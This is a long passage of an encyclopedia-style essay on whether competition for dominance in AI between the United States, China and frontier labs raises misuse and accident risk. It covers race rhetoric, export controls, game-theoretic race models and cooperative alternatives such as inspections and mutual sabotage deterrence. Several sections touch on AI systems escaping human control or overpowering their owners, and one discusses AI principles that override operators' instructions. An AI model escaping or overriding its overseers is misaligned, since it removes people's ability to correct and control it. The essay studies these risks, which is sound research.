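# Competition for dominance in AI: its effect on misuse and accidents, and the cooperative alternatives

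## The claim that competing for dominance makes AI more dangerous

Competition for dominance in artificial intelligence (AI) is rivalry in which a state or company seeks a lasting lead in the technology, large enough to let it set terms for others. Most writing about it concerns the United States and China, and frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many researchers argue that this rivalry makes AI more dangerous for everyone, including the winner, and that rivals would be safer if they cooperated. Others think the main danger is losing to the wrong rival, and that a secure lead held by a responsible state or company is safer.

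The claim is that serious harm from AI is more likely when actors compete for dominance than it would be if the same actors, with the same technology, settled for a share of the benefits or worked together. Showing that AI did harm during a race is not enough to support the claim, since some of that harm would have happened anyway.

AI can cause harm through misuse or accidents. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, whether by criminals, terrorists, companies or states. An accident is harm that nobody intended, including harm from a system that acts outside its developers' control. Rivalry could increase one without affecting the other, or even increase one while reducing the other. For example, a government that keeps its best model in a guarded facility to prevent a foreign power from stealing it also keeps it from criminals, but leaves fewer outsiders able to notice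 a flaw.

Negligence is hard to classify as either misuse or accident. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, participants argued over whether "accident" is the right word for an unintended catastrophe that someone carelessly allowed. Rohin Shah, one of the participants, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Negligent harm is an accident under the definitions above, but calling it one does not excuse those responsible.

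### What counts as competing for dominance

In ordinary market competition, a firm wants customers, and the firm that comes second can still do well. An arms race, in the strict sense, is a contest between militaries over weapons. Competition for dominance can involve both, but the competitor also wants to stay ahead permanently and hold others back. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes states and firms that control AI's infrastructure and use policy to keep their advantage and shut competitors out. Some company leaders talk this way too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of actions that "slow geopolitical rivals". The most extreme goal is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage.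 *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* describes the American version of that goal as using AI to make American values dominate the world's future.

A race is a competition in which arriving first brings a large advantage, so competitors benefit from speed. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet distinguishes this from many people building AI very fast, which they may do even if hurrying is not their best selfish strategy. The difference matters because people often use "we are in a race" to justify imposing risks on others or giving up on coordinating with rivals, and that justification fails if the incentives are not those of a race.

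*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) treats racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. That is a sensible description of the worry, but building the loss of safety into the word "race" makes half of the claim true by definition, so no evidence could count against that half. If racing is defined by incentives instead, whether racers cut safety remains an open question.

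Ordinary commercial competition can also produce disasters when no one is seeking dominance. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) cites the Ford Pinto, which Ford planned to design and build in 25 months under pressure from foreign competition and whose fuel tank could explode in rear collisions. It also cites Boeing's hurry to match Airbus, which preceded two crashes that killed 346 people. Neither company was seeking dominance over the world. If examples like these are the best evidence, they support a claim about competition in general. Someone who objects to competition for dominance in particular has to show that it adds to the danger, by increasing the pressure on rivals because the loser expects to lose for good, or by weakening restraint because no court or regulator stands above them.

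### Where the claim comes from

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), an early academic statement of the claim, separates the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as a race. The dangers it names include corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction is useful because race rhetoric can do damage even where no race exists, since a government that believes its rival is racing will start to race too. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, also argues that the arms-race narrative creates risks of its own. More recently, a group of essayists published by Cambridge University warned that the framing can be self-fulfilling, as Computer Weekly reported in *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

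The outcome of a race can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues object to the proposal that the United States should win and then oversee a safety regime for the rest of the world. They argue that an American monopoly on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could empower dictators inside the United States. This would be misuse by the winner after the race, and a well-run race would not prevent it.

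Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into four sources: malicious use, which is intentional; the AI race, a structural source in which pressures push actors into unsafe choices that are in nobody's interest; accidents within organisations; and "rogue AIs" that escape human control. Although they list misuse and racing separately, they connect the two at the end of their overview with a hypothetical company that saves money on information security to keep up with competitors and, as a result, leaks a model to somebody malicious.

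Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting risks into accidents and misuse. They argue that both labels describe only the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and so direct policy towards that person or system. In their view, the more important causes often lie further back, in the incentives. They argue that in many situations, changing one actor's behaviour would leave the risk about the same, because the next actor would face the same pressure.

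Zwetsloot and Dafoe's best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make it a technical accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit. The case shows quite convincingly that an "accident" can begin with a competitive incentive. But it is a single case, and it involved careers and market position rather than a contest for world leadership. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do give a reason to expect worse between states, which is that no common authority can change countries' incentives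 the way legislatures and courts can change those of companies at home.

Their objection means that the split between accidents and misuse, while still useful, has to be combined with an account of what happens earlier in the causal chain.

### Five links from rivalry to harm

The most familiar way that competition could make AI more dangerous is by reducing safety effort, meaning the time, money and computing power that a developer spends on making a system less likely to cause harm, which slows development somewhat. Rendall and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks) is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, and that a race would shorten the time available for safety research and draw resources away from it. Less safety effort leads mainly to accidents, but it can also lead to misuse,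 since the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping a would-be poisoner take work to build and test.

Rivals also keep secrets. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make joint safety research harder and to deprive the public of an informed debate. Secrecy is likely to cause more accidents, because a fault that one laboratory finds and hides can recur at another. It could increase misuse by keeping warnings from potential victims, or reduce it by keeping dangerous methods from attackers.

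Capabilities can spread, through theft or hasty release, to people who want to do harm. This link leads almost entirely to misuse. Examples include the leak imagined by Hendrycks and colleagues and a rushed publication of open weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run and alter a model. But rivalry is not the only motive for publishing. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a team that releases a model with biological research abilities because it hopes to speed up research and save lives. If most dangerous releases have motives like that, reducing rivalry would do little to prevent them.

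Fourth, competition can lead states to build autonomous weapons, tools for cyberattack and systems that retaliate automatically. Hendrycks and colleagues use invented figures to illustrate how sane leaders could decide to do this. Generals might estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI weapons if they proceed and a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they refrain, and choose to proceed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so first and left it at an operational disadvantage. Such systems can lead to both misuse and accidents. A state that attacks with one is misusing AI, although it would probably call this defence, and a false alarm that sets off two automated arsenals would be an enormous accident.

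Finally, a country that fears falling behind may resist rules that could slow it down. *Against the new space race* lists pressure on governments to regulate less among the three main faults of race rhetoric. This link leads to both misuse and accidents, and it makes the other four worse, because rules are the usual way to make every competitor spend on safety or security at once. It is also the easiest of the five to observe, because politicians openly cite the fear of falling behind when they oppose such rules.

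### Dominance as a stated aim

The claim matters more because the American government says openly that it is seeking dominance. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's intention of pursuing "global AI dominance". In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had already recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

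President Trump repeated the aim through 2026. In July, he said that the United States must stay ahead of China (*Trump says US must win AI race*, from the Indian news agency IANS, 2026). On 13 September, the day after the head of Anthropic called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, reporters asked Trump about slowing down or regulating the industry. He answered that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would itself help with the risks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics.

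On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). *'AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* (Hindustan Times) has "robust regulation" instead, which would be a broader refusal, but the longer transcript in *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) also has "globalist". The next day he put China second and said "there really is no third place", according to *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). At the same news conference, he said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on some joint guardrails for AI, the latest step in a dialogue between the two governments, but he did not describe them.

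Chinese leaders use different language. In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" but a symphony of international cooperation, according to the Daily Jagran. He has also offered developing countries help with AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of states. Still, CNAS notes that in 2017 China set the goal of becoming the global leader in AI by 2030. Supplying other countries with models and cloud platforms is a form of cooperation, but it is also a good way to gain influence over them.

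Whether China is racing for dominance is disputed. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear to be, and they cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people associated with the United States. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces much of that story to technology companies and investors, including Marc Andreessen, who used the prospect of Chinese "global dominance" to argue against safety regulation. The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his conclusion. Speeches are better evidence of how a government wants its aims to be seen than of how it behaves, and American conduct has been inconsistent. Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and has let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China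 under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race.

### What evidence could support or undermine the claim

Strategic argument can show that a link between competition for dominance and danger from AI is plausible, and what the link depends on, such as the loser expecting to lose permanently. It cannot show how strong the link is. Mathematical models can calculate how much rivals will cut safety, given certain payoffs and a certain trade-off between speed and safety, but they don't establish whether real governments and companies face those payoffs. In experiments and simulation games, people make real choices, though the stakes are tiny compared with those in the actual competition.

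Surveys of experts collect informed judgement, but nobody has yet seen a race of this kind finish. Experts also disagree with each other. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors differed over whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before AGI arrives.

Company conduct is more direct evidence, because the pressure and the decisions are both real, but the motives are hard to establish. A company that shortens its safety tests may be responding to pressure from a rival, or it may have found the tests useless, and outsiders can seldom tell which without internal documents or an investigation like the one into the Uber crash. Cases of misuse show that someone did harm with an AI system, but they are relevant to the claim only if an investigator can trace the attacker's access to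 the system, or its weak safeguards, back to rivalry.

Several findings would count against the claim. Developers might maintain or increase their safety effort as competitors catch up, perhaps because customers and courts punish unsafe products. Developers with a comfortable lead might use none of it for safety work, which would suggest that rivalry was never what limited that work. On misuse, it would seriously weaken the claim if attackers mostly relied on tools that universities, hobbyists or firms would have published even without rivals, or if open cooperation spread dangerous capabilities faster than competition does. Evidence that China is not racing would weaken the American case for racing, but not the claim that races make AI more dangerous.

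## Strategic arguments for and against seeking dominance

Advocates and critics of racing for dominance both tend to assume that AI could soon become powerful enough to let one state control the others. Advocates conclude that a democracy should reach that point first, with time to spare, while critics conclude that no state should be hurrying towards it.

### The case for a secure lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 online series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He illustrates the effect of a technological lead with the Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition was perhaps 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition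 destroyed it in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and could even let the leader find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival used them.

Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead would prevent accidents. He expects an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. In the middle of it, he thinks, the developer may need to stop for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A country that is two years ahead could do this and stay ahead, but one that is two months ahead would expect its rival to overtake it, so it would press on. Aschenbrenner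 calls using up part of a lead in this way "cashing in". He agrees with the critics that a close race is extremely dangerous, but his remedy is to get far ahead.

On misuse, Aschenbrenner argues that fewer states and groups should have the most powerful systems. American intelligence agencies believe that North Korea has a national biological weapons programme but only a "limited ability" to genetically engineer biological products. If North Korea stole a superintelligent system, it might overcome that limit. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to guard its own models and then enforce rules on everyone else's, as it did when it offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a non-proliferation regime.

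Another reason to seek dominance is fear of who else might win. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who could rebel, but Aschenbrenner points out that a robotic army could be perfectly obedient to one person, which might make a dictatorship permanent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". They also quote the American government's AI Action Plan, which calls it "imperative" for the United States and its allies to win.

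Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could replace a lead in AI. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. If being a few months ahead in AI brought permanent superiority, a country could gain it by cheating, and each side would race for fear that the other was about to do so. The economist Tyler Cowen is similarly pessimistic about rivals, and the subtitle of his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) warns that the government may be tempted to put the brakes on AI but "our enemies won't".

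Cowen also wants America to lead for the sake of soft power. On The Long Game, a podcast presented by Jake Sullivan and Jon Finer, he said that the whole world using Western-made AI would arguably be the biggest soft-power win in history. America could get that benefit by making models that people like to use, even if it couldn't disarm anyone. So an argument for American leadership in AI is not always an argument for dominance, although politicians often move from arguing for one to arguing for the other without noticing.

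### Export controls

The main tool for preserving a lead is the export control, a rule that bans companies from selling certain goods to a rival country or requires them to get a licence first. The United States restricts sales of highly capable AI chips to China, aiming to leave Chinese developers with fewer or worse chips so that they need more time or money to train a comparable model. In an interview for Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, Fedasiuk, an adjunct assistant professor at Georgetown University, argues that computing power is central to the competition between the two countries. Chips are also easier to keep from a rival than ideas are. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the essential recipe for a frontier model in a one-hour call.

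Aschenbrenner calls the controls "a huge deal", but his own figures suggest that they can only slow China down. In 2024 he estimated that Huawei's Ascend 910B chip gave a third to a half of the performance for the money of an equivalent chip from Nvidia, the leading American AI chip designer. But he also estimated that manufacturing the processor makes up less than 5 percent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and that chips make up 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would raise the data centre's total cost by about 6 percent at most. He was unsure how many chips China could make, which may matter more than the price. He also expected electricity, rather than chips, to be the tightest limit on the largest data centres, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total.

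Export controls also do not prevent theft. Aschenbrenner thought China could easily steal the key algorithms or a finished model from American laboratories, and he spent much more effort urging the laboratories to improve security than defending the controls.

Washington has also pursued the policy inconsistently. It has allowed H200 sales to China, and Philipp Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which compares Aschenbrenner's forecasts with later events, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the security response Aschenbrenner had expected. Giving up part of a lead for commercial reasons leaves less time for caution, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use the lead for safety.

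Export controls can also make agreement with China harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decision to race leads to two priorities, trying to slow competitors and avoiding rules that slow oneself. A Chinese official could therefore reasonably see the controls as evidence that the United States is already racing, even if an American official sees them as a way to buy time.

### The case against racing

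Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the case for racing rests on four assumptions, namely that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it alone gains a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who controls it, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. They first accept all four to see whether racing makes sense even then, and later question the second and fourth.

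The disagreement can be described as a game between two states, each of which can race or hold back. The scores below show how good each outcome is for a state, and each row revises the one above it. Only the order of the scores matters.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As advocates of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
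| After doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. In the second row, racing together is worse than in the first, but a state still prefers to race whether its rival holds back (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0). So even a convincing argument that a race would be terrible doesn't give either state a reason to stop unilaterally. A state has such a reason only when racing alone is no longer the best outcome, which depends on the decisive advantage being hard to get and on cooperation bringing real gains. The scores were chosen to express the paper's conclusions, so the table shows which premises matter but is no evidence that they are true.

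Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous under the assumptions used to justify it. These are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and chiefly concerned with survival.

The first danger they describe is war. A government that expects its rival to gain the power to disarm it has a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles to try to keep the war limited. They think a racing country could escape this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might keep the project secret, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres. Or its rivals might think they could win, but that requires a close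 race, which leaves no margin for safety. Better security against spies would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the technology, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

They also think that if a system did give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system able to defeat every army could defeat its owner's too, and an advantage that large probably requires a sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. The remaining danger is that the people who control the system could take over their own country.

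Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt), where each prefers to hold back if the other does and races only out of distrust. In their illustrative scores, holding back together is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, a state should also hold back when 10p > 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p is above 1/9. With the bottom row of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, p has to be above 1/3. With the top row, no value of p is high enough. These thresholds shouldn't be taken literally, but the two papers reach the same conclusion while implying that states need quite different levels of trust.

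Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) organise the case against seeking dominance around three risks to the country that races. It could lose, since at most one side can win and its efforts may provoke a rival that was not yet racing. It could start a war. It could also lose control of the AI, in which case neither country wins.

They worry less than Katzke and Futerman do about a deliberate attack. They think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But they see other ways a crisis could lead to war. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. Faster weapons leave less time to think, and a state that is falling behind might automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The two countries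 could also come into conflict over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

This paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, and both papers draw on *The Manhattan Trap*. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than agreement among three independent analyses would be.

### Is a decisive advantage attainable?

In *The AI Trilemma*, a discussion from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), Sebastian Mallaby explains the usual argument that the leader in AI will stay ahead. Once a model can write all the code for its successor, which then writes the next one, the argument goes, the leader improves too fast for anyone to catch up. Mallaby thinks people at Anthropic hold this view particularly strongly. He then raises the objection that this process faces frictions.

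The Gulf War comparison illustrates the difficulty of turning an AI lead into military power, because the coalition won with weapons it had already built in large numbers and trained its soldiers to use. A laboratory with a highly capable model does not yet have such weapons or trained soldiers. Aschenbrenner answers that robot factories would soon produce drones and missile interceptors by the million, so his argument depends on rapid progress in robotics as well as in AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a study by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at earlier general-purpose technologies and thought it rather unlikely that AI advances would quickly lead to military dominance.

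Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also ask how large a capability gap dominance would require. Perhaps an AI at capability level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case the leader has to get far ahead, which is difficult if followers can train their own models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal its weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means that a company can keep out the best-resourced states. They doubt that a few months of quick fixes would raise that to four or five. Aschenbrenner agrees that theft would wipe out the lead, but he is more hopeful that the laboratories can secure themselves in time.

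An intelligence explosion might open a large gap before anyone could copy or steal the leader's technology. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires some person or government to stay in control of the AI, and that they would be most likely to lose control during a very fast explosion. This is a good reply to someone who wants to win safely, but it does not rule out a state gaining a decisive advantage by taking the risk and being lucky.

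Others reject the idea of a single contest. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defence, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are following different paths to AI leadership, with no single finish line. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends that nations secure their place in global production networks instead of treating AI as zero-sum. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* counts 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe. These counts show that two countries dominate the field, but they don't measure how many months apart the two are.

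Doubts that a leader can gain a decisive advantage also weaken the safety case for racing, a point critics of racing rarely make. If followers catch up quickly, losing is less frightening, but a lead may also vanish before the leader can use it to improve safety. Still, the safety argument requires a much smaller lead than the military one. A leader seven months ahead could pause for six months and stay ahead, even if its rival were far from helpless.

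### Would a leader spend its lead on safety?

A leader can be cautious with less risk of being overtaken, and the models in the next section give a formula for how much difference a lead makes. But the leader may choose to go faster instead. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat a safety regime as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

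Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a deeper objection, based on a model by Joe Carlsmith in which a developer has a capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, the most capable AI it can handle safely. Safety research extends the range, and the developer can learn from testing when the frontier is about to pass it. The developer must then be able to stop, or it will run into the danger despite having detected it. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a country that races makes much of its safety research less useful by weakening its own ability to stop.

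Faster development also reduces the amount of research. If racing doubles the pace, each generation of AI lasts half as long before a stronger one replaces it, so researchers have half the time to study it or use it as an assistant.

Advocates of racing reply that researchers need powerful AI to learn how to control it. Results from weak systems may not apply to strong ones, and strong systems could do some of the research themselves. This is a serious argument, and it reduces the downside of going fast, but it applies only to technical research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that legislation and public debate take time however capable the AI is, and that keeping bad actors away from AI is partly a social problem. So even if a racing country solved alignment and avoided accidents from misaligned systems, it might still be badly prepared for misuse.

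Aschenbrenner could answer most of this by saying that he wants the country to hurry now so that it can slow down later. But it is hard to know when to switch. A government would have to believe its lead was real even though spies might have stolen it and, as Rendall and colleagues argue, measurements of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong. A government that is unsure whether it is two years or two months ahead will probably plan for the worst case and never use its lead to slow down.

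### Would the winner misuse its power?

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that superintelligence would let its owners crush dissent, and that this power would be a terrible temptation for anyone. For the United States, he places his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the constitution's division of power.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the US constitution could restrain whoever controlled the system. Whether that was a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, they would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans that the country had over its enemies. A coup would become much easier, and a robotic army that never disobeys would protect a dictator in Washington as well as one in Beijing. They suggest that an AI might need principles that override its operators' instructions, as good soldiers refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles takes philosophers,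 lawyers and public argument, and a fast, secret project would leave little room for them.

Supporters of seeking dominance can reply that the United States might abuse its power, but an authoritarian state would be more likely to. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States is preferable to one led by China or Russia, provided that the United States remains a liberal democracy. They worry that winning the race would itself undermine that condition. Their argument shows that we can't assume an American victory would be safe from misuse, though it cannot show that an American victory would be as bad as a Chinese one.

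Having fewer capable actors may not reduce misuse. Concentrating AI in one place would keep it from terrorists and North Korea, but the state that controlled it, or a few people within that state, could still misuse it, and no rival would be able to resist. People who mainly fear small groups with biological weapons therefore have reason to favour concentration, while those who mainly fear tyranny have reason to oppose it. They cannot settle the disagreement by counting possible offenders, because one tyrant with superintelligence could do more harm than a hundred criminals without it.

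### Is cooperation really unavailable?

Katzke and Futerman give an example that shows how much the case for building superintelligence depends on the chance that a rival will build it. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it refrains, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build the technology instead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control itself, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares about its own survival will build. But the 20 percent is not fixed. If talks and inspections could bring it below 10 percent, the same reasoning would lead the government to hold back. The example also leaves out war and the danger of a coup, both of which would make building less attractive.

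To assess whether talks and inspections could work, Katzke and Futerman draw on arms control research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that agreements are rare mainly because inspections have to reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing military secrets. Treaties are easiest when inspectors can tell the forbidden activity from ordinary civilian work and when the economy does not widely depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition. An attempt to build superintelligence might meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman admit that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power. Their case for cooperation therefore depends partly on how AI is built, and inspections may get harder the longer governments wait.

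The political record gives some support to the pessimists. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, saw "little sign" in June of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. Trump said in November that he had agreed on guardrails with Xi. This is a small piece of evidence against the pessimists, but nobody can judge its weight without knowing what the guardrails contain.

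The pessimism may also be partly self-fulfilling, as race rhetoric in general can be. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection to Aschenbrenner's claim that the contest is unavoidable. The objection isn't a complete answer, since a rival may have its own reasons to compete, but it does mean that a government cannot treat its rival's behaviour as fixed when deciding what to do.

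Aschenbrenner supports cooperation once it is clear that America will win. He wants America to then offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules. He and his critics therefore disagree largely about timing, where his position looks weak. Before the outcome is clear, the country that is losing has the strongest reason to attack or sabotage the leader. Afterwards, only goodwill would hold the winner to its promise of non-interference, so China would have little reason to wait for the offer.

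Countries can sometimes cooperate without an agreement. No country benefits if its rival loses control of an AI, so a country that discovers a way to prevent accidents has good reason to share it. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This reasoning applies less well to misuse by states, since each government may want to keep capabilities that it fears its rival having.

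### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a position between racing and trusting rivals, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each power threatens to wreck any rival project that seems close to superintelligence. It would start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and would bomb data centres only as a last resort. If every power believes these threats, none will try to build superintelligence. The proposal needs less trust than a treaty because each country relies on its own ability to damage rival projects.

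Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see some merit in using attacks, or the threat of them, to hold back rival AI projects and gain time for safety research, but they doubt that this could work for long. Algorithms and chips would keep improving even if every giant data centre stood idle, and developers might eventually not need giant data centres, which are easier for rivals to target. As companies strengthened their defences, sabotage and cyberattacks might also stop working, leaving only missile strikes. A government that misjudged where its rival was training a model could then hit the wrong building and start a nuclear war.

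The threats also work only on leaders who already believe that superintelligence is dangerous or decisive, and that their rivals think so too. Hiroshima showed leaders how destructive nuclear weapons were, but nothing comparable has happened with AI. A government that regarded its project as ordinary industrial research might not recognise the line it was about to cross. Other critics include Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who replied with *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

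Deterrence also conflicts with the secure-lead strategy over how well laboratories should be protected. Aschenbrenner wants them locked down so that nobody can steal the technology behind the lead. MAIM requires rivals to be able to sabotage them or, failing that, bomb them. Sabotage is not the same as theft, but defences that keep out saboteurs also tend to keep out thieves. A laboratory left open to a foreign intelligence service may also be open to others who want the model for crime or terrorism. Deterrence could therefore reduce accidents by slowing development, but it could also make misuse easier.

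### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Several of the disputed premises are at least partly empirical. Researchers can measure how quickly followers match a leading model, and security specialists can test whether a laboratory could keep out a determined state. Trade and investment records can show how much export controls slow China, and whether it is racing. Engineers can test inspection methods before any treaty depends on them. Companies that have already been ahead provide some evidence of whether leaders use their leads to improve safety, although states may behave differently.

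Other premises are harder to test, because nobody can observe whether superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent, or how an elected government would behave with absolute power, until it is too late to use the answer. Measurement also cannot settle how much risk of human extinction a country should accept to avoid domination by another. Katzke and Futerman recall that the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the first atomic test destroying the atmosphere. Someone who disagrees with Compton could accept all the critics' factual claims and still want to race.

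## Models of how competition trades safety for speed

In Katzke and Futerman's game, a state can only race or hold back. Real developers also have choices in between, such as running half of the planned tests, or delaying a release by a month instead of a year. Economists and philosophers have built models in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for speed. They look for an equilibrium, a set of choices where no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

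### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The other teams' precautions don't affect this probability, because those teams never finish.

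A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the example of e = 0.4, which means that a team considers a rival's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the American government thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of its own, so its enmity is 1.

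Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s and the runner-up then gets 1 − e. The runner-up is indifferent between the two when

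s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses a safety level of s = min(1, Δ/e), the highest at which it still wins, because the runner-up would gain by undercutting anything higher. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With enmity (e) at 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 percent. A lead of 0.4 raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the risk to 20 percent. If the lead stays at 0.2 but enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. Once the lead is at least as large as e, the leader chooses complete safety.

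### Bigger leads and lower stakes
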